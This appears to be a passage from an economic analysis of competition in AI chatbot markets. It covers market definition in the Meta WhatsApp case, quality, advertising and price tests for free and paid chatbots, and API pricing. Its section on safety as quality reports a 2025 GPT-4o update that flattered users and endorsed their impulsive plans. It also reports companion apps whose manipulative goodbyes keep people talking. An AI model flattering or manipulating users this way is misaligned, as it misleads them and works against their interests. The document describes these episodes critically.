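| European Commission | Consumer communication applications in the European Economic Area (Meta) | General-purpose AI assistants |

The Commission concluded that Meta had "at first sight" been dominant in messaging since at least January 2023. That is the legal standard for interim measures, which require an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The law firm Steptoe points out in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that the Commission still has to prove its case to the full standard. In 2001 a court suspended interim measures against another company, IMS Health, within a few months because the Commission's legal reasoning was open to serious doubt.

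On the AI side, both authorities drew the boundary by what the product does. The AGCM described Meta AI as a service that responds to general-purpose queries and interacts with people much as a virtual assistant does. The Commission likewise separated general-purpose assistants from bots that perform a particular task, a distinction central to its market definition according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*.

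Meta had made almost the same distinction in its own contract, which banned general-purpose assistants but allowed customer-support bots. Like the evidence about browser defaults in the search case, a company's rules can show which products it sees as rivals. They are weaker evidence of what users would do. Meta also said it made the rule because of the strain on its systems, which would not depend on whom it competes with.

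The authorities mostly avoided the problem of the zero price. When the Commission announced its order, it named a growing market and explained why losing WhatsApp could harm competition there, but did not mention a SSNIP, a SSNDQ or anyone's share of chatbot use. The AGCM did cite monetary estimates. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, these estimates had the value of the EU's generative AI market growing more than two and a half times between 2024 and 2026. Such figures show that AI is a real business, but they cover far more than free chatbots and do not help to find the market's boundary.

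Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* cites the subscriptions that ChatGPT, Claude and the French chatbot Le Chat sell as a sign that people want AI assistants separately from messaging. This is convincing evidence that ChatGPT is a separate product from WhatsApp, since hardly anyone would pay for something that a messenger already provides, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is separate from Google Search.

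This loose definition is easier to defend in the WhatsApp case than it would be in the Texas case. X and xAI need a market boundary because their case against OpenAI depends on OpenAI's share of that market. The Commission needs to know only that general-purpose assistants compete with one another and that Meta's rule removed all of them from WhatsApp except Meta's own. Adding search engines to the market would make the harm look smaller but would not change Meta's position in messaging.

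### When zero becomes a fee

The WhatsApp case did involve a price, but it was charged to AI companies rather than consumers. These companies could use the interface for free before October 2025, and Meta began charging them in March 2026. The Commission decided that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. According to Chan, Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details.

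As with a charge for a free chatbot, an increase from zero can't be judged as a percentage. The Commission looked instead at whether companies could afford to stay. This is sensible, because a developer that earns nothing from most of its users could lose money on each message if it also had to pay Meta. But it makes the result depend on how rich the developer is, since a fee that drives out a start-up might be trivial for OpenAI. Meta used this point against the Commission, complaining that it had allowed "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" to use a paid product for free while European businesses paid for it.

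The AGCM's example was a smaller company, the Spanish assistant Luzia, which built its position largely on WhatsApp. Steptoe considers the decisive question to be whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable or merely attractive, and the answer may differ for Luzia and OpenAI. ChatGPT had 938 million app downloads by July 2025, so it could reach people without WhatsApp. Luzia might lose most of its users if it lost access to WhatsApp. If the Commission has to show that the ban would eliminate effective competition, it can't rely on Luzia alone, because several large chatbots could keep competing after Luzia had gone.

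### The company that owns the channel

In both disputes, the company that could shut a chatbot out owned a distribution channel, a product through which chatbots reach users. Apple decided which chatbot Siri would pass questions to, and Meta decided which ones could answer inside WhatsApp. Both companies also had an interest in AI. Meta has its own assistant, and Apple, according to X and xAI, feared what chatbots might do to the iPhone.

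Even a developer with 80% of chatbot use needs the consent of companies like Meta to offer its chatbot on their platforms. OpenAI was the alleged monopolist in the Texas case, yet Meta's new terms shut ChatGPT out of WhatsApp along with much smaller rivals. OpenAI's share of the chatbot market, however calculated, did not give it the power to stay. Anyone looking for concentrated control only among the companies that train models would miss the control that platform owners have over deployment.

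The channel's power is limited, though. Meta could keep ChatGPT out of WhatsApp but not off people's phones. Apple has more control because it runs both Siri and the iPhone's App Store, and a chatbot it removed from both would be available on the iPhone only through the browser. Either company could refuse to carry a model or set conditions for carrying it, but neither could make OpenAI release a model it wanted to withhold or change the safeguards on ChatGPT's own website.

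A gatekeeper of this kind could be useful or harmful for safety. A messaging company with two billion users could refuse to carry a chatbot that gave dangerous advice, which would affect more people than most laws do. It could also cite safety to get rid of a competitor. The Commission's order limits Meta's freedom to do either, since Meta must admit other companies' assistants on its earlier terms, which had no restriction aimed at them. To exclude a chatbot as unsafe, Meta would now have to rely on its general rules for businesses and would probably have to convince the Commission that competition was not the real reason.

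## A quality test for a free chatbot, worked through with numbers

X and xAI's one-sentence price test would have to measure the effect of worse terms, instead of a higher price, to cover free users. No court or competition authority appears to have run such a test on chatbots, but the calculation is short enough to illustrate with invented figures. They show that the test can work, but not when a free user costs the company more than he or she earns it.

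### Ten cents from tighter limits

In an invented example, one company owns every free chatbot. Each user brings in $1.00 a month and costs $0.60 to serve, which leaves a margin of $0.40. The company then lowers the daily message limit. People send fewer messages, so the cost of serving each user falls to $0.50 and the margin rises to $0.50.

After the change, 80 users bring in $40 a month, the same amount 100 users brought in before. The change is therefore profitable if fewer than 20% of users leave, which matches the critical loss formula. Because the company owns every free chatbot, users count as leaving only if they switch to a search engine or some other product, or give up. If 12% leave, free chatbots are a market. If 30% leave, mostly for search engines, the official adds search engines to the proposed market and repeats the test.

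A real change in one chatbot's limits would be a poor guide to that percentage, because people with several apps can open another when they reach the limit. The imagined monopolist would tighten the limits on every chatbot. About one AI user in five has several apps, according to figures cited in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026).

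The example also assumes that income stays at $1.00, which may be wrong for a chatbot funded by advertising. If people send a sixth fewer messages and see a sixth fewer ads, income drops to about $0.83 and the margin to $0.33. The company is then worse off without losing any users, so the market would appear too narrow under the test even if users had no alternative. Switching everyone to a model that is cheaper to run would be a better change to test, because it cuts costs without reducing the number of ads.

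*The SSNIP Test and Zero-Pricing Strategies* (Mandrescu, 2018) describes a similar problem for online platforms in general. Quality often costs a lot to develop but little to provide, so a monopolist would save almost nothing by making the service worse. Chan and colleagues contrast chatbots with web browsers, which cost practically nothing to supply to one more person, whereas every AI reply uses computing power and electricity. Making a chatbot worse therefore saves real money, so chatbots are more suitable for a quality test than most free products. The cost of each reply also means that a company can lose money on a user.

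### When each user loses money

Suppose each user brings in only $0.50 a month. Before the change, the company loses 10 cents a month on each user. Afterwards, cost equals income, so the company breaks even however many users stay, and the formula for critical loss divides by zero. If the tighter limits had saved only 5 cents per user, the company would still lose 5 cents on each user who stayed, so it would do best if they all left.

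Any quality cut that saves money now counts as profitable, so an official would conclude, without learning anything about the alternatives, that free chatbots are a market. The $1 charge for loss-making users failed for the same reason.

The average cost per user can hide the fact that a company gains by losing its heaviest users. Suppose each user again brings in $1.00 a month, but ten users in every hundred send so many messages that they cost $3.30 each, while the other ninety cost $0.30 each. The average cost is still $0.60. If a tighter limit drives away exactly those ten, monthly profit from the original hundred rises from $40 to $63.

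Actual income from advertising is still low. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and more than a billion weekly users. That is about 8 cents a month per weekly user, although many of them see no ads, so those who do must bring in more. OpenAI's targets are $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target* (2026). The second target would come to more than $8 a month for each of today's users. A free user could go from a loss to a large profit by 2030, which could change the result of the test even if people's alternatives stayed the same.

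### What a free user may be worth later

Companies usually have a reason to serve people at a loss. *Market Definition in Industries with Dynamic Demand* (2021) explains that firms in young industries often treat low prices as an investment, because customers who get a good deal now help demand grow later. A fairer test would include the value of that later demand.

Upgrades are the easiest part to count. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every 17 other users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one free user in 200 subscribes each month, stays for eight months and yields $12 a month after costs. Each new subscriber is worth $96, which adds an expected 48 cents a month per free user. In the loss-making example, this raises the margin before the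 change from minus 10 cents to 38 cents, and the margin after it to 48 cents. The test then works again, with a threshold of about 21%.

The threshold depends heavily on which plan we assume users upgrade to. At the start of 2026, OpenAI expected its $8 plan, ChatGPT Go, to reach 112 million users that year while the $20 Plus plan shrank to 9 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* (2026). If new subscribers choose Go and the percentage margin is the same, an expected upgrade is worth only 19 cents and the threshold rises to 52%. If 30% of users would leave, free chatbots are therefore a market when Go is the usual upgrade, but too narrow a market when Plus is.

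Message limits also lead some free users to subscribe. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Go allows ten times as many messages as a free account, so a developer that tightens the free limit may gain more from upgrades than from lower computing costs. Counting those extra upgrades would raise the threshold further.

Data is harder to value. Prompts can help a developer improve its models, but the billionth user's prompts presumably add much less than the millionth's. An economist could ask what the developer pays for comparable data elsewhere, or how much worse its next model would be without the prompts, though only the developer could answer the second question.

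An official also couldn't just copy these values from OpenAI's accounts. One reason to serve a free user at a loss is to keep that person away from Google, and a company that owned every chatbot wouldn't have that reason. The official could instead leave profit out, as the European Commission usually does when it considers a drop in quality, and ask only how many people would leave and where they would go. This is probably the more honest choice for a product that loses money on its users, even though it means giving up the threshold.

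### Ten cents from advertising

Newman proposed the SSNIC, the test based on an increase in a non-monetary cost, partly because he had seen such increases happen. American radio was free to listeners both before and after a 1996 change in the law, but radio companies merged rapidly after the change, and in many places they gave more airtime to advertisements as competition declined.

Chatbots now have advertising too. OpenAI announced its plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), and on 9 February it began showing ads to logged-in American adults on the free and Go plans. By the end of August the ads had reached more than 40 countries. They first appeared below ChatGPT's answers, and in October Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI was also testing ads shown while users wait for a reply.

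Suppose each user sees 100 ads a month, worth one cent each, and costs $0.60 to serve. If the monopolist adds ten ads, income per user rises to $1.10 and the margin rises from $0.40 to $0.50, so the threshold is again 20%. But the users who stay may use the product less. In an experiment with sponsored search results, described in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026), engagement fell steadily as the number of ads rose. If the remaining chatbot users ask 5% fewer questions, the margin rises only to $0.475 and the threshold falls to about 16%.

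A 10% increase in ads also needs a starting level above zero. ChatGPT had no ads before February 2026, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of them, while Google includes ads in its AI search summaries by default, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). An official who tested all free chatbots together would have to increase ads from zero on some of them, and the price test had the same problem.

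Mandrescu rejects the SSNIC altogether and prefers a quality test. Ads differ in number, length, size and frequency, and no common unit covers all of these. European law also lets companies collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, so a company might be unable to demand more however much market power it had.

OpenAI's *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer daily messages. Someone who considers this offer and keeps the ads must value the extra messages more than being rid of the ads. If OpenAI randomly varied the number of messages lost, it could learn how many messages users would give up to avoid ads. An official could then use messages as a rough common unit for comparing more ads with tighter limits. Many people never open their settings, so the experiment would have to show them the choice directly.

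Copenhagen Economics' *Quality* suggests making a similar comparison in money, by inferring the price of ads from what people would pay to avoid them. ChatGPT's subscription prices are a poor measure of that amount, because the cheapest plan without ads also includes better models.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. This is weak evidence about substitution, since people can trust ChatGPT and still use it less, and they can scroll past an ad without dismissing it. The number of people who left because of the ads would be much more useful. It would overstate the imagined monopolist's losses, because it would include people who moved to an ad-free rival such as Claude, whom the monopolist would keep. If even that number were small, it would be good evidence that free chatbots are a market.

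### Ten cents as a price

The monopolist could instead charge everyone 10 cents a month. The margin would again rise from $0.40 to $0.50 and the threshold would again be 20%, but people would probably react differently. Mandrescu recounts that when Microsoft bought Skype in 2011, the European Commission noted that over 75% of Skype's users would switch if they had to pay for its free services. If 75% of chatbot users left, the monopolist's profit per hundred original users would fall from $40 to $12.50. An official would conclude that free chatbots are far too narrow a market, even if hardly any of the same people would have left over ten extra ads.

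The Skype figure probably exaggerates the effect, because Skype's users could switch to free rivals, while the imagined monopolist would charge for every chatbot. But experiments also suggest that the first cent matters more than later ones. In the chocolate experiment, according to Dan Ariely's book *Predictably Irrational* (2008), 73% of customers chose a 15-cent truffle over a one-cent plain chocolate. When both prices fell by a cent, making the plain chocolate free, only 31% chose the truffle.

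Unlike that experiment, which removed a price, a test of chatbots would add one. A monthly charge also requires people to enter their card details, which may put them off more than the 10 cents would.

A price of zero does not prove that companies are competing. *The Specialness of Zero* (Gans, 2019) describes a model in which a monopolist chooses to charge nothing. Chatbots could therefore stay free after one company took over the whole market, and users would notice its power only in usage limits, ads and worse answers.

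### Which quality gets worse?

Several aspects of a chatbot's quality can be measured, at least roughly. The last two columns of this table are guesses about how people would respond if all free chatbots got worse in the same way.

| Quality | Possible measure | Who would notice first | Where they might go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Messages allowed per day | Heavy users | Paid plans, coding assistants |
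| Speed | Seconds until the answer is complete | People with quick questions | Search engines |
| Model version | Which model answers | People with difficult tasks | Paid plans, human experts |
| Accuracy | Errors on a fixed set of questions | People who check the answers | Search engines, reference sites |
| Privacy | How long the company keeps chats, and for what uses | People with sensitive questions | Models that run on their own computers |

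The choice of which aspect of quality to lower can decide the case. Suppose slower answers would save the monopolist 10 cents per user, but 25% of people would leave, mostly for search engines. That exceeds the 20% threshold from the first example, so search engines belong in the market. Now suppose a lighter model, which makes more mistakes, would also save 10 cents per user, but only 5% of people would notice and leave. Free chatbots are then a market by themselves. X and xAI would presumably choose the second test. The first gives more support to *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024), which argues that AI products may often share a market with products that don't use AI.

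Mandrescu wants competition authorities to decide how to choose which quality to test before they run the test. One sensible rule would be to test whatever the disputed conduct is likely to make worse. If two chatbot companies want to merge and their documents discuss lowering the limits on free use, the authority should test lower limits.

The test would find market power where there is none if it used whichever worsening of terms the fewest people notice, even though a clever monopolist would choose that change to increase its profit. A restaurant on a street full of restaurants can switch to cheaper cooking oil without losing customers, because they don't know that they have a reason to use the many alternatives.

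The drop in quality has to be large enough for people to notice, and the usual 5 to 10% may not be. Copenhagen Economics doubts that most users would notice if ads took up 5% more of the screen. Mandrescu cites an estimate that quality may have to drop by as much as 25% before people change their behaviour. In 2013 the OECD observed that few competition authorities had managed to make quality a systematic part of their analysis.

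### Safety as a kind of quality

The European Commission lists security and privacy protection among the qualities it may consider when it defines a market. The list is open-ended, so it could also cover the safeguards that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers. If users left a chatbot whenever its developer weakened those safeguards, competition would help preserve them.

Many users would not notice if the developer removed a safeguard, because ordinary requests, such as one for a soup recipe, never trigger it. A user who wants to break into a neighbour's email account regards the chatbot's refusal as a defect and would welcome the change. The harm would fall on the neighbour, who may not use the chatbot at all. A test that counts how many users leave would therefore treat the change as harmless or even as an improvement.

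Two episodes at OpenAI in 2025 suggest that users may prefer a less safe product. In April the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company later said that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that users who tried it before release had seemed to like it. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have encouraged the flattery. If OpenAI had run a quality test on those trial users, they would probably have preferred the worse version.

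In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. This is weaker evidence of a taste for flattery, since people also objected to the lack of warning and to losing a model that suited their writing or their work. Neither episode produced a public count of how many people left. The complaints in April also show that some users object to an unsafe change once they can see it.

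A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared a retuned assistant with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. Users of the retuned version agreed with it and expressed appreciation more often, and the share still using it after seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher. There was no significant change in how often users gained an insight. Nothing suggests that the retuned assistant was unsafe, and people may have agreed with it more because its answers were better. But a company that measured only retention could not tell whether its assistant had become more helpful or just more agreeable.

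OpenAI made the decisions in both episodes. It released the flattering model and withdrew it, and it replaced GPT-4o and then brought it back for subscribers. Users could influence these decisions only by complaining or leaving. If weakening a safeguard drives nobody away, the result does not help find the edge of a market, but it is evidence of power over deployment because customers do not limit that decision.

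### Could somebody make safety count?

A survey could tell people what had changed, for example that a chatbot now gives dangerous medical advice twice as often, and ask whether they would still use it. This would deal with users not knowing about the change, but people often don't do what they say they will. It would also do little to capture harm to the neighbour with the email account, since respondents may sincerely disapprove of a chatbot that helps intruders and keep using it for recipes.

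Business buyers have stronger reasons to care. A bank that offers customers a chatbot may have to pay for the chatbot's bad advice. It can test a model before buying and switch to another if the safeguards get worse. Free users may benefit, because the developer may find it simplest to give everyone the safeguards the bank demanded. But the developer can instead set safeguards separately for each product. The bank also mainly wants to avoid harm to itself and its customers, which may not include the harm a stranger could do with the same model.

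Regulators could send auditors instead. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes to the six most-downloaded AI companion apps for manipulative replies designed to keep people talking. If such a reply works, the user stays longer, which any test based on use would count in the product's favour, but an auditor can record the reply as a defect. Published audits would also help users and business buyers see differences in safety that they would otherwise miss.

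Even a perfect audit would not make users leave a chatbot because it harms somebody else, so safety is a poor quality to use for defining the market. An authority would do better to define it by qualities that users notice, such as usage limits or speed, and then use audits to judge whether a company with market power has let safety decline. The European Commission could do this when it assesses competition as a whole. A legal minimum safety standard would protect other people more directly, because it would bind the developer whether or not any customers left.

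## ChatGPT subscriptions and paid model access: what prices show where they exist

ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, and companies that use a developer's model through its API pay by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. An official could try the standard price test on either product. ChatGPT subscribers have sued over what they paid, and economists have studied token prices in enough detail for a rough version of the test.

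### Subscribers against Microsoft

In October 2025 eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed by the law firm Bathaee Dunne, alleges that Microsoft kept ChatGPT expensive by controlling the computers that ran it. OpenAI had agreed to buy computing power only from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft had a reason to ration that supply because it sells a competing AI assistant, Copilot. The subscribers allege that it did so, and that they therefore paid too much for a slower and less capable ChatGPT.

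The subscribers' main evidence comes from June 2025, when Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing power from Google. OpenAI's token prices fell by as much as 80%, and new models and image features soon followed. The subscribers call this a "powerful natural experiment".

The fall in token prices would help the subscribers' case more if they had been buying tokens. One of the eleven subscribers had joined in February 2023 and was still paying $20 a month in October 2025, so the subscription price had not fallen. The subscribers therefore have to argue that they got a worse product for the same money, which is a claim about quality even though the product has a price. Token prices also fell after the period for which they claim an overcharge, which ends on 1 February 2025.

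Token prices were falling everywhere. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of capability drops by about 70% a year, so an 80% cut is roughly sixteen months of ordinary decline. The study also gives the subscribers some support, because most of that decline comes from new models, and developers rarely cut the price of one already on sale. OpenAI's cut to the price of o3 in June 2025 was therefore unusual, but a late response to cheaper rivals would explain it about as well as the end of a shortage.

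The subscribers' comparison with competitors is also problematic. They say that when the Chinese developer DeepSeek started a price war in early 2025, OpenAI's models still cost 136 to 200 times as much as DeepSeek's. If customers stayed with OpenAI at those prices, they can hardly have seen DeepSeek as a close substitute. But the subscribers' argument requires DeepSeek to be a close enough substitute for its prices to show what OpenAI should have charged.

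In December 2025, Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration (Law360, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*). At a hearing in April, it called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). In September 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts threw out the antitrust claim but refused to order arbitration (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

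It is unclear whether market definition played any part in the dismissal. A judge could have rejected the claim however the market was defined, because the subscribers bought from OpenAI and any harm from Microsoft reached them only through OpenAI's decisions. But market definition could also have mattered, because Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier as well as its competitor, and since the American Express case, a plaintiff who challenges an agreement between a supplier and its customer has had to define a market.

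If the subscribers have the facts right, Microsoft also had some power over deployment, because it rationed computing power and so delayed models and features that OpenAI wanted to release. Microsoft had no say over their safeguards. The subscribers allege that the contract still allows Microsoft to restrict OpenAI's purchases of computing power.

### Can a subscription market leave out the free version?

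The subscribers call their market the "Consumer Generative AI Market" but are inconsistent about whether it includes free chatbots. In one paragraph they say OpenAI created the market in late 2022 with ChatGPT, which was free, and in another they say the launch of ChatGPT Plus created it in February 2023. They claim an overcharge from 30 November 2022, more than two months before anybody could buy a subscription. DeepSeek, their example of a company that entered the market and cut prices, offered its chatbot to consumers for free.

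Leaving out free versions is reasonable if few subscribers would go back to them. People who pay $20 a month have already decided that the paid version is worth that much more to them than the free one. The choices of the 97% of consumers who don't pay are little evidence of what these subscribers would do. OpenAI's cancellation records would be much better evidence, since they could show how many people keep using ChatGPT for free after they stop paying.

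Suppose the subscription again has a 60% margin, so that a monopolist could profitably raise the price to $21 if it lost less than 7.7% of subscribers. If 5% gave up or went elsewhere and another 4% moved to free versions, the 9% loss would make the rise unprofitable, and an official would add free versions to the market. A monopolist who also owned the free versions would still lose most of the income from the 4%, but it could lower the free usage limits while it raised the price. If this persuaded half of the 4% to keep paying, the loss would be 7% and the price rise would be profitable. A test of the wider market therefore needs to worsen both versions together, not just raise the subscription price.

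Adding free versions to the market would not change shares of subscription revenue, because free users pay no subscription, but it would greatly change shares of users. The subscribers could therefore concede that free chatbots belong in the market and still argue that OpenAI dominated it, as long as the court measured shares by subscription revenue.

### A price test on tokens

API prices allow a better test because buyers pay for each token and can see what every developer charges. Much of the research uses OpenRouter, a reseller that offers hundreds of models through one connection. A customer can switch models by changing one line of text.

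*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and compared use of established models before and after three major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, but use of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became popular without visibly taking users from comparable models. Such comparisons can mislead if something else changes in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. The study also could not show how buyers respond to price, which Fradkin called perhaps the most obvious open question.

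Eight months later, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) published a first estimate of how customers respond to price in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. A better model may be both more expensive and more popular, so comparing different models can be misleading. They therefore compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. They also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity. When a host's price was 1% higher, its customers used about 1.1% fewer tokens.

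A host that raised its price by 5% would then lose about 5.6% of its sales. With a 60% margin, the rise would be profitable as long as the host lost less than 7.7%, so under the test, one host's copy of one open model counts as a market of its own. This can't be right, because other companies sell the same model. At least ten hosts offered each of 14 open models in late 2025.

The estimate is probably too low for this purpose because it reflects short-run price changes. The standard test concerns a lasting price rise, and business customers need time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimated that buyers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a change in the models on offer. OpenRouter's software can also send requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the response may not come from customers' decisions.

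Zhang and colleagues found an even lower figure for different models. A version that cost 1% more had about 0.7% less use, after they allowed for capability, speed and other differences. A 5% price rise would therefore lose 3.5% of sales and pay off at any margin, since the critical loss for a 5% rise never drops below 4.8%. But if customers responded so little to price, the developer should have raised it already. Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that expensive models may have advantages that their data do not measure, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

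A developer's margin can also be used to test whether paid access is a market. With the same 60% margin as the $20 subscription, a developer at its most profitable price would again lose about 8.3% of sales from a 5% rise. A monopolist who owned every model would profit from the rise if it kept as few as about one in thirteen of those customers. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models from other developers take about four fifths of the market share that a leading model loses as it ages. If people who leave over price behave similarly, the monopolist would lose only about 1.7% of sales. On these figures, paid API access to language models easily qualifies as a market, and a narrower group of models might too.

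Evidence on total demand supports the same conclusion. Demirer and colleagues expect total demand to respond much less to price than demand for a single host does. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes total demand as inelastic, meaning that use falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. A company that owned every model could therefore raise its revenue by charging more. This does not show whether OpenAI could do the same, because its customers can switch to Anthropic or Google.

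### Losing share without losing customers

The four-fifths figure may exaggerate how much buyers move between developers. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which summarises work by Fradkin and his colleagues, concludes that demand for a new model rarely comes from other developers' customers. Both findings rely on OpenRouter data, yet they seem to contradict each other.

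The two studies differ mainly in what they measure. Fradkin and his colleagues counted tokens in the weeks around a release, while Zhang and colleagues tracked shares over a year in which spending on the platform grew about twelvefold. A model can keep every customer and still lose most of its share if new business goes elsewhere. Among leading models still on sale a year after launch, the typical share had fallen by about 91%, but revenue by only 8%. An official who wants to know whether customers would leave over a higher price should not treat the whole 91% as departures.

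Some buyers do switch models, however. Zhang and colleagues also examined 277 applications and found that models lost share within individual applications almost as quickly as across the whole platform. This rules out the explanation that old applications kept their models while new ones used newer models. But an application may still have kept its old work on one model and given its new work to another.

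A narrower market could be defined around a task, but one drawn around Claude for programming in spring 2025 would have lasted about six months. At that time, programmers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens, although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding benchmark, 72.9% against 60.4%. This could have suggested that Claude faced little competition in programming. In August 2025, however, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that soon displaced Anthropic's as the most used for programming on OpenRouter.

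Figures on multihoming can also overstate how much buyers divide their work between models. Fradkin found that popular coding and chat apps each used several models, but such apps often let users choose, so one programmer may always pick Claude while another always picks Gemini. Demirer and colleagues found that just over half of the companies they studied on Azure used a single model in a given month. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to one model, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives more than dividing work between them. But a company that has tried a second model can leave the first more easily, so even light multihoming may restrain prices.

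Buyers responded much more to capability than to price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplied a model's share by about fifteen. A developer that let its models fall behind would lose business far faster than one that charged 5% more. So an official may learn more from a quality test than from a price test, even for a product that has a price.

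### Who counts API sales

Nobody publishes complete sales figures for API access, and the available estimates come from sources with quite different views of the market.

| What they measured | Result | Method | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise API use | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% | Survey of business buyers | Menlo Ventures, which ran the survey, invests in Anthropic |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, 2025 | Largest developer 25–50%, second 15–30% | Public usage data from one reseller | Three of the four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models |
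| Paid revenue on OpenRouter, 2024–26 | Ten largest model versions 88% in a typical week | Tokens multiplied by list prices | The authors work at universities |

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) presents the enterprise figures as facts about April 2026, but they match a survey that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, published in mid-2025. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that Anthropic leads, and it chose whom to survey, though this does not make the numbers wrong. Their age may be a bigger problem, because Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point during 2025.

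OpenRouter's records show what people actually used, which a survey can't. But its customers are mostly app developers who want to be able to switch models, and about half of their recent use is programming. Large companies with negotiated contracts are missing. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to change models than most, so the data are likely to make the market look more competitive than it is.

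The market share of open-weight models also depends heavily on whether it is measured by tokens or revenue. These models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, and they had about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. If every open model cost a tenth as much as every closed one, that quarter would account for only about 3% of the revenue.

### Cheap models and expensive training

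Falling prices are the best-known evidence that developers compete. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020. By early 2026 Google charged 10 cents for a model of similar or better quality, a 600-fold drop, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The study finds that prices fell faster after May 2024 and attributes this to competition, especially DeepSeek's low prices and OpenAI's release of the cheap GPT-4o mini.

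Prices would have fallen even under a monopoly, since models have become much cheaper to run and a monopolist usually passes on part of a saving. How often individual prices change is more informative. In a given week, hosts of open models were about three times as likely to change a price as sellers of closed ones. Open models' weights are free to download, so any company with enough computers can undercut an expensive host. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in about a year.

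It is less certain that open models restrain the price of closed ones. Customers who already turn down a 90% discount are unlikely to leave over another 5%. They may want better support or reliability, or care about abilities that benchmarks miss. The price test depends on customers who find the choice close, and the average discount doesn't show how many there are. Open models could also become a weaker substitute if their developers stopped publishing new ones.

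Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that fierce competition could give way to a market dominated by a few companies. Training a leading model is a huge fixed cost, while serving one more customer is comparatively cheap. Spending $1 billion on training takes a tenth of the revenue of a developer that sells $10 billion of access, but all the revenue of one that sells $1 billion. One general model can also serve many industries, so a large developer can spread the cost further than a specialist can. Korinek and Vipra also worried that companies controlling chips, cloud services or popular software could extend their power into AI.

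Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks, so no developer can rely on one good model for years. Developers have to keep paying to train new ones, which favours companies that can afford it. The number of developers selling closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while dozens of new developers offered open ones.

Developers also keep their positions longer than their models do. When a release puts a developer ahead of its main rivals, the lead shrinks by about 40 to 50% over a year. Zhang and colleagues detected no decline in the resulting extra revenue within a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost three quarters of its share within four weeks in early 2025, but much of that share went to Anthropic's next model. Measuring share by model therefore makes the industry look less stable than measuring it by developer.

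The evidence so far suggests vigorous competition among a small group, though that group may grow as open models keep improving.

### Ten apps and three models

Measuring market shares by application can hide how much the applications depend on the same developer. Suppose ten AI writing apps each have a tenth of the market. The HHI is ten times 10 squared, or 1,000, which is below the 1982 threshold of 1,800. If seven of the apps run on one developer's model, two on another's and one on a third's, the shares measured by model are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the HHI is 4,900 + 400 + 100, or 5,400.

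Both figures are correct. The low one shows that customers have many apps to choose from if one raises its price, while the high one shows how far a fault can spread. If the most popular model starts giving wrong advice about drug doses, seven apps may give it on the same day, and a user who leaves one of them has a good chance of choosing another that runs on the same model.

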